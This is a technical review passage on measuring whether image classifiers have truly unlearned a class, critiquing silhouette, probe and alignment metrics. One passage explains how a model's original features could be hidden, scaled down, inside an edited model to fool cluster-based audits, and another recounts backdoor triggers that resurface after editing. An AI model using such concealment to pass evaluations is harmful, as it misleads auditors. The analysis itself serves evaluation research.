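| Silhouette score | 0.99 | −0.31 |
| Estimated overlap, bandwidth 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of the best linear classifier | 100% | 100% |

For the forgotten point at $(0,0)$, the average distance to its own class stays at $a=1$. Its average distance to the retained class falls from about 100 to $(1.005+0.1+1.005)/3\approx0.70$, so its silhouette drops from 0.99 to −0.30. A threshold of 0.05 on the first coordinate still separates the two classes perfectly, even though by silhouette the forgotten class has merged into the retained one. Multiplying that coordinate by 1,000 restores the original layout.

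The silhouette score fails here because the irrelevant spread in $y$ dominates every distance once the informative direction is short. A linear classifier can still use the informative direction by giving it a large weight. Stretching that direction raises the silhouette score without adding any information about the class.

The true density overlap does not have this weakness, because any invertible linear map preserves it, not just uniform scaling. If an invertible matrix $A$ multiplies every embedding, the density of the forgotten class at a point $z$ becomes $f(A^{-1}z)/\lvert\det A\rvert$, and the same holds for $g$. Substituting $u=A^{-1}z$ gives

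$$\int\min\{f(A^{-1}z),g(A^{-1}z)\}\frac{dz}{\lvert\det A\rvert}=\int\min\{f(u),g(u)\}\,du=\theta.$$

The kernel estimate does change, as it did under uniform scaling with a fixed bandwidth. In the example, with a square box of side 1 on each point, the boxes of the two classes lie 99 units apart before the squeeze. Afterwards, each forgotten point's box shares 90% of its area with a retained point's box, so the estimated overlap is 0.90. Choosing the bandwidth relative to the overall spread of the data corrects for uniform scaling but wouldn't help here, since only one direction has changed.

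One solution is to whiten the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that their total covariance is the same in every direction. Whitening makes the layouts before and after the squeeze identical, with a silhouette of 0.33 for both. But it also magnifies directions that contain little except noise, and a collapsed network has many of those. With 512 dimensions and few images, whitening could hide a real cluster.

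Someone could also exploit the same weakness deliberately to deceive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the original model's features can be added to the hidden layer of any model without changing its outputs, by connecting those features to the output with zero weights. A linear probe can then recover anything from the modified model that it could recover from the original.

If the visible model is a retrained one, multiplying the hidden copy by 0.001 would also keep it from noticeably changing the variance or silhouette scores, because the copy would add almost nothing to any distance. A linear probe could still use the copy if its training allowed large enough weights, but a penalty on large weights or a short training run can make it miss a direction in which the embeddings vary little. Linear probes therefore also need a check on scaling.

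### Removing a direction entirely

A map that squeezes a direction to exactly zero cannot be undone. *POUR* bases an unlearning method on such a map, an orthogonal projection, and uses neural collapse to justify it. The ten-class example shows why the projection preserves the retained classes. Removing every embedding's component along the forgotten mean $\mu_k$ changes the mean of each retained class from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i+\mu_k/9$. These nine means still have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two is now −1/8, the value neural collapse predicts for a nine-class network.

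The forgotten class moves to the origin, which lies 0.99 from each retained mean. If the classes had collapsed completely, the forgotten class would still be a single point, with a variance of 0 and a silhouette of 1, and a nearest-centroid test would identify it every time. But a linear probe trained only to separate forgotten from retained images would fail, because the origin lies in the middle of the retained means and no straight boundary can isolate it.

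Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a related gap in a real network. Their projection edit removes, at one layer, the directions in which forgotten images differ most from retained ones, relative to the spread of the retained images. A linear probe for separating the two groups explained 1.4% of the variance in the labels at that layer and 46% one layer later. The later layer receives its input from the edited one, so the information must still have been in the edited layer, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

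Their work on backdoors shows that earlier layers can also keep what an edit removes from a later one, so a low residue at the edited layer does not rule out residue in the layers before it. They planted triggers in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the same kind of edit to remove their effect. The triggers' success rate at the output fell from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%. After edits to the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored it to 76–100%, while a model without a backdoor stayed at 1–2% after the same step.

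### Contracting the class to a point

One-Point Contraction, Jung and colleagues' own method, makes a compact group on purpose. It trains the network to reduce

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,\ell(m(x),y)+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert m(x)\rVert,$$

where $m(x)$ is the list of output scores for image $x$ and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The additional term pulls the scores of forgotten images towards zero. If all the scores are zero, the model gives every class the same probability.

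Jung and colleagues prove how close to this the model must come. If the scores of an image have length at most $r$ and there are $C$ classes, the entropy of its prediction exceeds

$$\log\!\left(1+(C-1)\,e^{-r\sqrt{C/(C-1)}}\right).$$

With ten classes and $r=0.1$, the entropy is at least 2.21, while complete uncertainty has an entropy of 2.30.

This method is also intended to contract the embeddings to the origin. If it succeeds for a single class, the variance approaches 0, the silhouette approaches 1 and the overlap with the retained classes approaches 0. All three results would be read as signs of a strong residue, but the compactness comes from the unlearning loss, not from the original training on the class. The rule that low variance means residue therefore identifies the wrong cause. Comparing the result with a retrained model wouldn't correct this error, because it would only confirm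 that the class is more compact in the unlearned model.

The result changes when several forgotten classes contract to the same point. The variance of each class is still near 0, but its silhouette is also near 0 because the class is as close to the other forgotten classes as to itself. The two measures therefore give conflicting results, which they don't when only one class contracts, even though the method has treated every class in the same way.

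Jung and colleagues tested recovery after removing three classes at once from CIFAR-10, three from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 20 of the 200 in Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes. For the column "New classifier", the attacker fits a final layer to labelled images and doesn't need the original model.

| Model | Feature mapping, CIFAR-10 | New classifier, CIFAR-10 | Feature mapping, SVHN | Feature mapping, Tiny-ImageNet |
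|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| SalUn | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 67.2% |
| Retrained | 70.4% | 72.4% | 88.4% | 70.6% |
| One-Point Contraction | 44.2% | 31.6% | 50.6% | 27.6% |

One-Point Contraction resisted recovery better than the retrained model in every column, and accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 94.4% in the original model to 93.1%. Jung and colleagues openly put preventing recovery ahead of imitating a retrained model, and the method succeeds by that standard, but the 26-point gap on CIFAR-10 is a failure if the aim is to be indistinguishable from retraining.

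They describe the recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 as near 30% and in line with chance. A figure near 30% fits the new classifier, but the map recovered 44.2%, and chance among ten classes is 10%. On the training images, the new classifier recovered exactly 33.333%, as would be expected if it gave every image from the three classes the same one of their three labels. It would then recognise that an image belonged to the contracted group but not which class it came from.

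If so, the resistance depends on having several forgotten classes that can be confused with each other. With only one class at the origin, recognising the group would identify the class, and recovery could approach 100%. The high silhouette score of a single contracted class would then correctly indicate that the class is recoverable, even though it would suggest the wrong cause. Repeating the attacks with one contracted class would test this.

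The contraction also seems incomplete. The loss acts on the ten output scores, but the embedding has 512 dimensions, and any component at right angles to all ten of the final layer's weight vectors doesn't affect the scores. The embedding can therefore be large even when the scores are small. Differences that remain in those directions may explain why the map recovered more than a third of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, where twenty classes share the point, the 27.6% recovered is also well above the 5% expected from guessing among them.

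On Tiny-ImageNet test images, the map recovered less after SalUn than from the retrained model (67.2% against 70.6%), but on training images of the same classes it recovered more (84.5% against 71.0%). This suggests that SalUn left a memory of particular images but no extra knowledge of the class in general.

Jung and colleagues also tried to reconstruct forgotten images from their gradients. One-Point Contraction resisted this attack, but nearly all the other models were vulnerable, including the retrained model, which had never seen the images. The attacker received the true gradient of each target image, which contains much of the information needed to reconstruct it. A successful reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the model remembers the image.

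### Breaking up the cluster

If a surviving cluster is a sign of incomplete unlearning, an obvious response is to design a method that destroys clusters. Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, do this using only the forget set. They add random noise to the forgotten images and train the network to reduce

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i-\lambda H(\bar p).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns the forgotten class for image $i$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over a batch of $N$ images, and $H$ is entropy. The first term lowers confidence in the forgotten class. The entropy term encourages the batch's predictions to spread over many classes, because the forgotten images might otherwise all move to one retained class and form a new cluster there.

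On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this took under ten seconds and left accuracy at 0.10% on the forgotten class and 79.4% on the retained classes. The retrained model reached only 77.3% on the retained classes, compared with 94.7% for the same architecture in Gao and colleagues' study. Le and colleagues don't give the original model's accuracy, so we don't know how much accuracy DECAF loses. Weakly trained networks are also poor tests of whether a method breaks up tight clusters, since their classes may never have become compact.

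Le and colleagues judge the clusters by imagining an attacker who has embeddings but no labels. They run several clustering algorithms, once with nine clusters and once with ten, and score the best result each time. If ten clusters fit better, they infer that the forgotten class still forms a separate group. They describe clustering only the forgotten images, but comparing nine clusters with ten makes sense only for images of all ten classes.

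They use the silhouette and two related scores. The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. The Davies–Bouldin index compares the width of each cluster with its distance from the neighbour it is hardest to tell apart from, and a lower value means better separation. The table shows the silhouettes, the verdict from all three scores, and a relearning index, which is the time the unlearned model needs to relearn the class divided by the time the retrained model needs. The ideal relearning index is 1.

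| Method | Silhouette, 9 clusters | Silhouette, 10 clusters | Verdict | Accuracy on retained classes | Relearning index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.106 | 0.102 | Safe | 77.3% | 1.00 |
| DECAF | 0.185 | 0.183 | Safe | 79.4% | 0.38 |
| Forget–Contrast–Strengthen | 0.218 | 0.205 | Safe | 84.5% | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.179 | Unsafe | 82.5% | 0.10 |
| Masked Small Gradient | 0.085 | 0.080 | Unsafe | 71.7% | 0.02 |
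| Gradient ascent | 0.052 | 0.049 | Unsafe | 37.1% | 0.10 |

The verdicts match a rule under which a model is safe if all three scores favour nine clusters. Fine-tuning fails by 0.001 on the silhouette score, and DECAF passes by 0.002. Margins this small could easily change with another random seed, and the study doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. It also doesn't report how many forgotten images the attacker groups correctly, which would be the direct test.

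DECAF doesn't do better on the absolute scores either. Le and colleagues say that a lower silhouette after unlearning indicates better forgetting, but DECAF's is higher than fine-tuning's and well above the retrained model's. Gradient ascent has the lowest silhouette of all, probably because it damages the whole network, which classifies only 37.1% of the retained images correctly.

The relearning index gives a more useful comparison. DECAF scores highest among the approximate methods, so it probably removed more than the others, but its model still relearns the class in 38% of the time the retrained model needs. Forget–Contrast–Strengthen, which contrasts forgotten embeddings with others, passes the cluster test, but its model relearns the class in 4% of the retrained model's time.

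Le and colleagues claim that the noise, the lowered confidence and the entropy term each disrupt a different property of the cluster. They tested variants with each one removed, but report only accuracies, a combined score and a membership-inference result for them. Without cluster scores, the experiment can't show which of the three broke up the cluster, or whether any did.

### When a method targets the measure

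Compactness is a reasonable sign that a class is still recoverable if the unlearning method was not designed to change compactness. Such a method tends to keep the class both compact and recoverable when it leaves most of the features intact. A method that aims at compactness can break this connection, because it can meet a silhouette target by squeezing the embeddings along one direction, as in the six-point example, and still leave the class fully recoverable.

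Measuring similarity to the original model has the same problem. *Erase at the Core* (2026) trains several layers at once to forget, and counts lower similarity to the original model in those layers as progress. But linear CKA is sensitive to rescaling in a single direction, and squeezing one coordinate of the six-point example lowers its CKA with the original layout from 1 to 0.004. A value near zero would suggest that the model had learned entirely new embeddings, when a single multiplication could restore the original ones.

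The risk exists even when no one intends to deceive. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest silhouette score will favour settings that lower it in any way, including through distortion and general damage. Xiao and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they used attack accuracy to tune orthogonal unlearning and replay. Late-layer updates can also match a retrained model on one recovery test without anyone aiming for it, as happened in the SalUn ablation on CIFAR-100.

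A low score is therefore better evidence if the method's designers neither trained against the measure nor used it to choose settings. In Gao and colleagues' remedy, for example, the final layer classifies by class means, so the nearest-centroid test predictably gives almost the same accuracy as the outputs. After SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten class was 33.8% for the outputs and 35.5% for the nearest-centroid test, but 60.7% for the linear probe, which the remedy does not constrain directly.

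The target should also be the range of scores from retrained models instead of the lowest possible score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods with five retrained models on two small image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The unlearned class was easier to relearn after gradient-based methods than in the retrained models, and harder after projection edits. No approximate method stayed within the retrained models' range on every probe.

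## Where a retrained model puts a class it has never seen

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe classes that a retrained model has never seen as collapsing towards a few similar classes, with low intra-class variance. In their t-SNE plot of test-image embeddings from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, the automobiles had merged with the trucks. A network trained on CIFAR-100 without beavers put the beavers among the shrews. The argument from a surviving cluster relies instead on retrained models spreading the forgotten class out or mixing it with other classes, and the rule that low variance signals a residue depends on the spreading.

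### Two reasons for a compact class

The embeddings of a class can be compact because the network learned to group them in their own region, or because it never learned the class and places its images among those of a similar one. Training made the truck embeddings compact, so images from an unseen class that share most of their features with trucks land in the same small region.

Suppose two retained classes have collapsed to the points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The table compares three positions for the forgotten class, assuming the embeddings at each location are very tightly grouped.

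| Position of the forgotten class | Variance | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Merged with the class at (1, 0, 0) | 0 | about 0 |
| Half with each retained class | 0.5 | −1 |

Only the silhouette score distinguishes a class that forms its own cluster from one that has merged with another class. Comparing the unlearned model's intra-class variance with a retrained model's doesn't make this distinction. If the retrained model has merged the class and the unlearned model has kept it as a separate cluster, both variances are near 0 and the comparison shows no residue.

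### The class membership inference test

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a test on this observation, which they call the class membership inference attack. (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, uses the earlier name MIA-NN.) For automobiles, it works as follows:

1. Take a retrained model and record its output score for "truck" on test images of all the retained classes.
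2. Train a binary classifier on that one number to tell trucks from the other retained images.
3. Apply the classifier to test images of automobiles and record the share it labels as trucks.
4. Do the same for every other retained class, and average over three retrained models. The class with the highest share is the nearest neighbour.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the unlearned model, using the nearest neighbour only. The gap between the two shares is the result.

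The retrained models placed 90.10% of automobiles among trucks, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. After SalUn, only 6.51% were placed there. The gap was similar for beavers and shrews (74.87% against 6.53%) and for the handwritten digits 8 and 3 (74.61% against 7.39%). Automobiles are not an extreme case in CIFAR-10, since the averages over all ten classes were 95.27% for the retrained models and 9.62% for SalUn.

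The attacker doesn't need the original training data. In another experiment, the original model was trained on half of CIFAR-10 and the attacker's single reference model on the other half. The reference model scored 83.1%, and SalUn scored 2.11%.

However, the test uses output scores, so it can't establish where the embeddings are. In the earlier calculation, the ten classes are fully collapsed and any two class means have an inner product of −1/9. If we add the automobile weight vector to the truck weight vector and then negate the automobile vector, the truck score becomes $1-1/9=8/9$ for both trucks and automobiles, and −2/9 for every other class. The classifier then labels every automobile a truck and keeps perfect accuracy on the retained classes, although no embedding has moved.

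### Tilted reweighting

Their unlearning method, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), teaches the model to give forgotten images the predictions that a retrained model would probably give. It starts from the probability $p_y$ that the original model gives to each class $y$, removes the forgotten class $f$ and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$r_y=\frac{p_y}{1-p_f}.$$

It then tilts the result towards similar classes:

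$$q_y=\frac{r_y\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j\ne f}r_j\,e^{\beta s_j}}.$$

The similarity $s_y$ is computed from the angle between the final-layer weight vectors of class $y$ and the forgotten class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution is the closest to the original predictions among all distributions over the retained classes with a given average similarity to the forgotten class. The model then trains on the tilted probabilities for forgotten images and on the correct labels for retained ones.

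Suppose the original model gives an image 90% for automobile, 5% for truck, 3% for ship and 2% for cat. Removing automobile and rescaling the rest gives 50% for truck, 30% for ship and 20% for cat. At the default setting of $\beta=10$, the tilt gives truck a weight of 0.15. Without the tilt, each of the nine remaining classes would have a weight of 0.11. If the other eight classes share the remaining weight equally, the target for truck rises from 50% to about 59%.

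This modest change has a large effect on the test. Without a tilt, 47.2% of automobiles are classified as trucks, compared with 82.1% at $\beta=10$ (83.63% in the main experiment) and 98.6% at $\beta=20$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the result at $\beta=20$ as stronger robustness, but it overshoots the test's target, which is the retrained models' 90.1%. Accuracy on the retained classes also drops to 77.67%. The closest match is $\beta=15$, at 87.8%, with retained accuracy only half a point below the default.

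TREW directly raises the truck score of automobiles, which the test measures, so its good result partly follows from its design. TREW looks less successful under U-LiRA, a different attack that uses single images to distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. The ideal accuracy for this attack is 50%, and it reached 71.12% for TREW, 71.91% for SCRUB and 97.50% for SalUn. Yet only 9.74% of automobiles passed as trucks after SCRUB, so a model can put a class among the wrong neighbours and still do about as well as TREW against U-LiRA.

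### Separate clusters, scatter and merging

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also drew t-SNE plots for several other methods. In these plots, some methods keep the automobiles in their own cluster, one scatters them, and some move part of the class towards similar classes. Only the retrained model and TREW merge the automobiles fully with the trucks. The table lists these descriptions beside the test results. L2UL uses only the original model and the images to be deleted. SCAR moves the embeddings of forgotten images towards other classes.

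| Model | Automobiles in the t-SNE plot | Automobiles that pass as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Separate cluster | 6.51% |
| ℓ1-sparse unlearning | Separate cluster | 10.95% |
| L2UL | Scattered | 24.01% |
| SCAR | Partly merged | 56.08% |
| Fine-tuning | Partly merged | 76.65% |
| TREW | Merged | 83.63% |
| Retrained model | Merged | 90.10% |

L2UL places automobiles in several regions that don't correspond to any particular retained class, so their variance should be high, and a rule that treats high variance as forgetting would rank L2UL above a retrained model. But a network that never saw an automobile wouldn't be expected to place one among the frogs. Scatter on this scale comes from the unlearning procedure, and it may also reflect general damage to the network. Over all ten classes, L2UL's accuracy on the retained classes averaged 87.86%, compared with 94.83% for retraining.

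An unlearned model may retain knowledge of the forgotten class even if it sends that class to the same neighbours as a retrained model. Fine-tuning comes fairly close to retraining in this test, but the Reminiscence Attack still identified the forgotten class in fine-tuned models about 87% of the time.

The evidence for compactness is weak because it consists of t-SNE plots, which can hide or exaggerate spread, and the study reports no variance for any model. One experiment supports compactness indirectly. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues computed the similarities separately for each image, the share of automobiles classified as trucks fell from 82.1% to 65.6%. They attribute the drop to retrained models treating images of an unseen class much alike, but noisier training targets could have the same effect.

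### How complete the merging is

Other researchers describe retrained models differently. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without one class and saw images of that class spread around the space, mostly at the borders of other clusters. They infer that a retrained model classifies such images with low confidence. In Habbati and colleagues' t-SNE plot, cats form a looser group after retraining and overlap only partly with neighbouring classes.

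Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of class. In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) found that a ResNet-18 retrained without trucks classified 69.32% of trucks as automobiles, 13.47% as airplanes and 12.60% as ships. A class split among three neighbours in this way can't be as compact as one that merges with a single neighbour.

Khalil and colleagues also measured how far trucks lie from the centroids of the retained classes. After normalisation, the average distances in the retrained model are 0.90 for automobiles, 0.95 for ships and 0.96 for airplanes. If the retained classes had collapsed to equally spaced points and every truck sat exactly on its predicted class's point, the average distance to automobiles would be about a third of the distance to airplanes. The reported distances differ by only 6%, so most trucks would have to lie well away from any centroid, as Chen and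 colleagues describe. However, the figures are hard to rely on because Khalil and colleagues don't explain the normalisation, and they label the results as class unlearning in one place and as the deletion of random images in another. A model retrained after random deletion would still have a truck cluster, so nearly equal distances to the other classes would be normal.

The silhouette gives a firmer indication. Let $V$ be the variance of the forgotten class, $W$ the variance of its nearest retained class, and $\delta$ the distance between their centroids. The earlier condition for a positive silhouette, averaged over the forgotten images, implies that a negative score requires, at least roughly,

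$$V>W+\delta^2.$$

If the forgotten class has a negative average silhouette, it must be more spread out than its neighbour, unless its images are divided among several neighbours. Retrained models in the SalUn ablation gave the forgotten class an average silhouette of −0.09, so unseen classes were usually either wider than the trained classes around them or divided among them. "Low intra-class variance" may still be a fair description compared with random scatter, but not compared with a class the network has learned.

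An unlearning method doesn't always put a class in the same place, either. When Khalil and colleagues used SalUn to remove trucks, the model classified 66.05% of them as automobiles, close to the retrained model's 69.32%. In the SalUn ablation, the model classified automobiles as birds. Khalil and colleagues ran SalUn for 50 epochs, while the ablation used 10 and the study by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used 15. The longer training on the retained classes may have made similarity between classes affect the predictions more than the wrong labels did.

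### Dimensional alignment

In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han trained a ResNet-18 on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and then added the tenth, trucks, to see what learning a class changes. Before the network had trained on trucks, the truck embeddings were dispersed among the known classes and drawn towards the most similar ones. Afterwards, they moved away from the other classes and formed their own cluster. Seo et al. argue that unlearning should reverse this movement.

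They measure it by asking how much of the forgotten class lies in the directions that the retained classes already use. Let the columns of $F_f$ be the embeddings of the forget set, and let $U$ contain the $k$ main directions of the retained embeddings. The dimensional alignment is

$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac{\lVert F_fF_f^{\top}UU^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert F_fF_f^{\top}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the forgotten embeddings lie entirely within the retained directions and 0 if they lie entirely outside them. Seo and colleagues averaged it over five forgotten classes per dataset:

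| Dataset | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Retraining raises the alignment on every dataset. This increase, computed on the full embeddings, is evidence that a retrained model places an unseen class among the known ones rather than in a separate region. The increase is much smaller on datasets with more classes, so the measure is less able to distinguish good unlearning from bad on those datasets.

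Alignment can be high whether the forgotten images merge with a known class, scatter among the known classes, or remain a separate cluster. In the three-dimensional example above, it is 0 for the class alone at (0, 0, 1) and 1 for both the merged class and the divided one. It would also be 1 for a tight, separate cluster at (3, 3, 0), which lies in the plane of the two retained classes but far from both.

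Across the eight unlearning methods Seo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, alignment correlates moderately (−0.62) with linear-probe accuracy on the forgotten class, though they write that it consistently correlates well with their other measures. Plain gradient ascent nearly matched the retrained model on the probe (66.8% against 65.4%) but not on alignment (0.55 against 0.79). Their own method trains the network to increase alignment, so its exact match of 0.79 is weak evidence by itself. But it also came close to the retrained model on measures it didn't train on, with 66.4% on the probe and identical scores on two measures of how well clustering finds the class.

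In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) use a similar idea to edit the weights. At each stage of the network, they split the forgotten class's mean into a part that the retained means can reproduce and a remainder, then make the next layer less sensitive to the remainder. To judge the result, they compare the forgotten class with a novel class that the network never trained on. They expect the two to be similar but not identical, because the unlearned network still has low-level features it learned from the forgotten class. A model retrained without that class would not have learned those features from it, so by the retraining standard they count as residue.

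Hatami and colleagues use t-SNE only as an illustration and rely on matrices of the dissimilarity between classes, from which they subtract the retrained model's matrix. Unlike alignment or a single silhouette score, this comparison can show which retained class the forgotten one has moved towards. The matrices are for a five-layer network after unlearning of the frog class, and they are presented as coloured images, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

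### Neural collapse on new classes

An unseen class can also be compact without being absorbed. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, asked whether neural collapse extends to classes that a network never trained on. For two classes with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they compute

$$\frac{V_1+V_2}{2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2},$$

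which is small when the classes are compact relative to the distance between them. They prove that if the training classes and the new classes come from the same distribution, the expected ratio for two new classes is at most the average for the training classes plus terms that shrink as the number of training classes grows.

The experiments used networks trained on 5 to 60 classes from four image datasets. The more classes a network had trained on, the lower the ratio was for new classes, and the better a simple classifier could recognise them from five examples each. The ratio for new classes usually stayed well above the ratio for trained ones, except on a dataset of handwritten characters. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the theory, also links the effect to a large number of training classes with many examples each.

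A network retrained on 99 classes may gather images of the hundredth into a fairly compact and separate group. Separation therefore suggests that a class hasn't been absorbed into the others, but it doesn't prove that the network learned the class. The grouping should be weaker on CIFAR-10, where the network is retrained on only nine classes.

However, Galanti and colleagues compared new classes only with each other, whereas a forgotten class also has to be separated from trained classes. Their theorem also becomes uninformative when two class means lie very close together, as those of automobiles and trucks do. If both classes have a variance of 0.1, the ratio of variance to squared distance between the means is 0.1 when the squared distance is 1, but 2 when it is 0.05. The same unseen class can therefore look well collapsed when compared with other new classes and thoroughly merged when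 compared with a trained one. A follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), distinguishes this kind of collapse from the weaker property that each image lies nearest to the mean of its own class. An unseen class can have the weaker property without being compact.

Training on more classes improves a model's general features, but it also adds more classes that an unseen class can overlap with. The second effect appears to be stronger in Seo and colleagues' results. Their F1 score measures how well clustering picks out the forgotten class, where 1 is perfect. The original model scores 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on Tiny-ImageNet, while the retrained model scores 0.54 on CIFAR-10, with nine retained classes, and 0.19 on Tiny-ImageNet, with 199.

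## Cohesion and separation across four architectures

Most of the embedding evidence so far comes from ResNet-18, so it can't show whether compactness means the same thing in other networks. *DISCERN* compares two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, with two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ViT-B/16 relates every image patch to every other, while Swin-T relates patches only within small windows, which makes it somewhat more like a convolutional network.

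The analysis pools seven unlearning methods that work without the retain set, including random labelling and two forms of boundary unlearning. Each run removed one class, and the runs covered ten classes on CIFAR-10, ten on MNIST and twenty on CIFAR-100. Cohesion is the average distance between two embeddings of the same class, which equals the average of $a(i)$ in the silhouette formula. Separation is the average distance between embeddings of the forgotten class and those of the nearest retained class.

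Cohesion affects separation because the average distance between two classes, as in the silhouette, depends on their spread as well as on their centroids. Separation can therefore fall when the forgotten class tightens, even if its centroid hasn't moved.

*DISCERN* gives both measures in Euclidean and cosine terms, each as a difference from the original model and from the retrained model. The table shows the median differences in cohesion for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, in that order. A positive number means the forgotten class is more spread out than in the reference model.

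| Network | Euclidean, against original | Cosine, against original | Euclidean, against retrained | Cosine, against retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +2.7, +2.2, +3.2 | +0.113, +0.110, +0.124 | +2.0, +1.8, +0.7 | +0.036, +0.050, +0.048 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | +1.2, +0.3, +2.3 | +0.331, +0.471, +0.296 | −3.7, −5.8, −0.4 | +0.081, +0.258, +0.093 |
| Swin-T | −5.0, −3.1, −2.6 | +0.046, +0.096, +0.002 | −14.6, −16.0, −19.5 | −0.226, −0.112, −0.213 |
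| ViT-B/16 | −0.13, −0.02, −0.44 | −0.003, +0.001, 0.000 | −8.6, −8.1, −8.4 | −0.283, −0.305, −0.205 |

### Compared with the original model

In Euclidean distance, unlearning tends to spread out the forgotten class in convolutional networks and concentrate it in transformers. The effect is significant on all three datasets for ResNet-18 and both transformers, but on none for EfficientNetV2-S. By the cosine measure, unlearning clearly spreads out the class in both convolutional networks but hardly changes it in the transformers. In Swin-T, the class spreads out slightly by the cosine measure, although it becomes more concentrated in Euclidean distance.

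The concentration in ViT-B/16 also extends beyond the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, the median Euclidean change was −0.13 for the forgotten class, −1.54 for the retained classes and −2.78 for classes from another dataset that the network had never trained on. The forgotten class therefore became slightly looser relative to the retained classes. In Swin-T, however, the forgotten class tightened more than the others.

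Architecture may not be the only cause of the contrast. Unlearning could change only the classifier and last stage of each network, which hold about three quarters of the weights in ResNet-18. ViT-B/16 has twelve equal blocks instead of stages. If only its last block could change, that would be about 8% of the weights, which may be why the forgotten class kept its shape in this network.

The results for separation are more uniform. The forgotten class moved closer to its nearest retained class in eleven of the twelve network and dataset combinations by Euclidean distance, and in ten by cosine. Retained and unseen classes mostly moved closer to their neighbours too, which means much of the shift is a contraction of the whole embedding space.

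### Compared with the retrained model

By Euclidean distance, the forgotten class is tighter than it is in the retrained model in nine of the twelve combinations. ResNet-18 is the exception: the class is more spread out on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and shows no significant trend on MNIST. By cosine distance, the class is tighter in six combinations, more spread out in three and shows no trend in three. All the negative medians come from the transformers.

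The two comparisons together also show roughly how retraining affects the class. For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, the class after unlearning is 0.13 tighter than in the original model but 8.6 tighter than in the retrained one, so retraining must have increased the average distance by about 8.5. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the same calculation gives an increase for every network and dataset, in both Euclidean and cosine distance. This supports the premise that a model never trained on a class represents it more loosely. The approximate methods did not reproduce this loosening in ViT-B/16 and loosened the class too much in ResNet-18.

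The distance to the nearest retained class shows a similar pattern. By cosine distance, the forgotten class was significantly farther from this neighbour than after retraining in ten of twelve combinations, and never significantly closer. On CIFAR-10, the medians suggest that the approximate methods moved the class between 45% and 65% as far as retraining does. Euclidean distance showed no consistent direction. The class was closer than after retraining in five combinations and farther in four, and the other three showed no trend.

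In a transformer, the forgotten class is too compact and at too wide an angle from its neighbour, which fits the argument that its cluster survives unlearning. In ResNet-18, the class is slightly too loose but still too far away. The looseness conflicts with the SalUn ablation, where a ResNet-18 kept the forgotten class as a tight, separate cluster that retraining dissolved. All the networks in *DISCERN*, including the "retrained" ones, started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the unlearning methods had no retain set. Architecture alone can't explain the direction of the difference if ResNet-18 gives opposite results in two studies.

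### The tests and the eleven exceptions

Each combination has 70 or 140 differences, one per method and forgotten class. *DISCERN* removes outliers, then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether these differences lie systematically above or below zero. For the two transformers together, the p-values for Euclidean concentration relative to the original model are $3.6\times10^{-7}$ on CIFAR-10, 0.03 on CIFAR-100 and $2.9\times10^{-8}$ on MNIST. For the two convolutional networks, the p-values for dispersion are $1.2\times10^{-11}$ on CIFAR-100 and 0.0043 on MNIST, and there is no trend on CIFAR-10.

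The test assumes independent values, but seven methods forget the same class and share the same reference model. *DISCERN* therefore fits a second model with a random effect for each forgotten class and reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that depends on which class was forgotten. In 133 of 144 configurations, this share was zero or the model could not estimate it properly.

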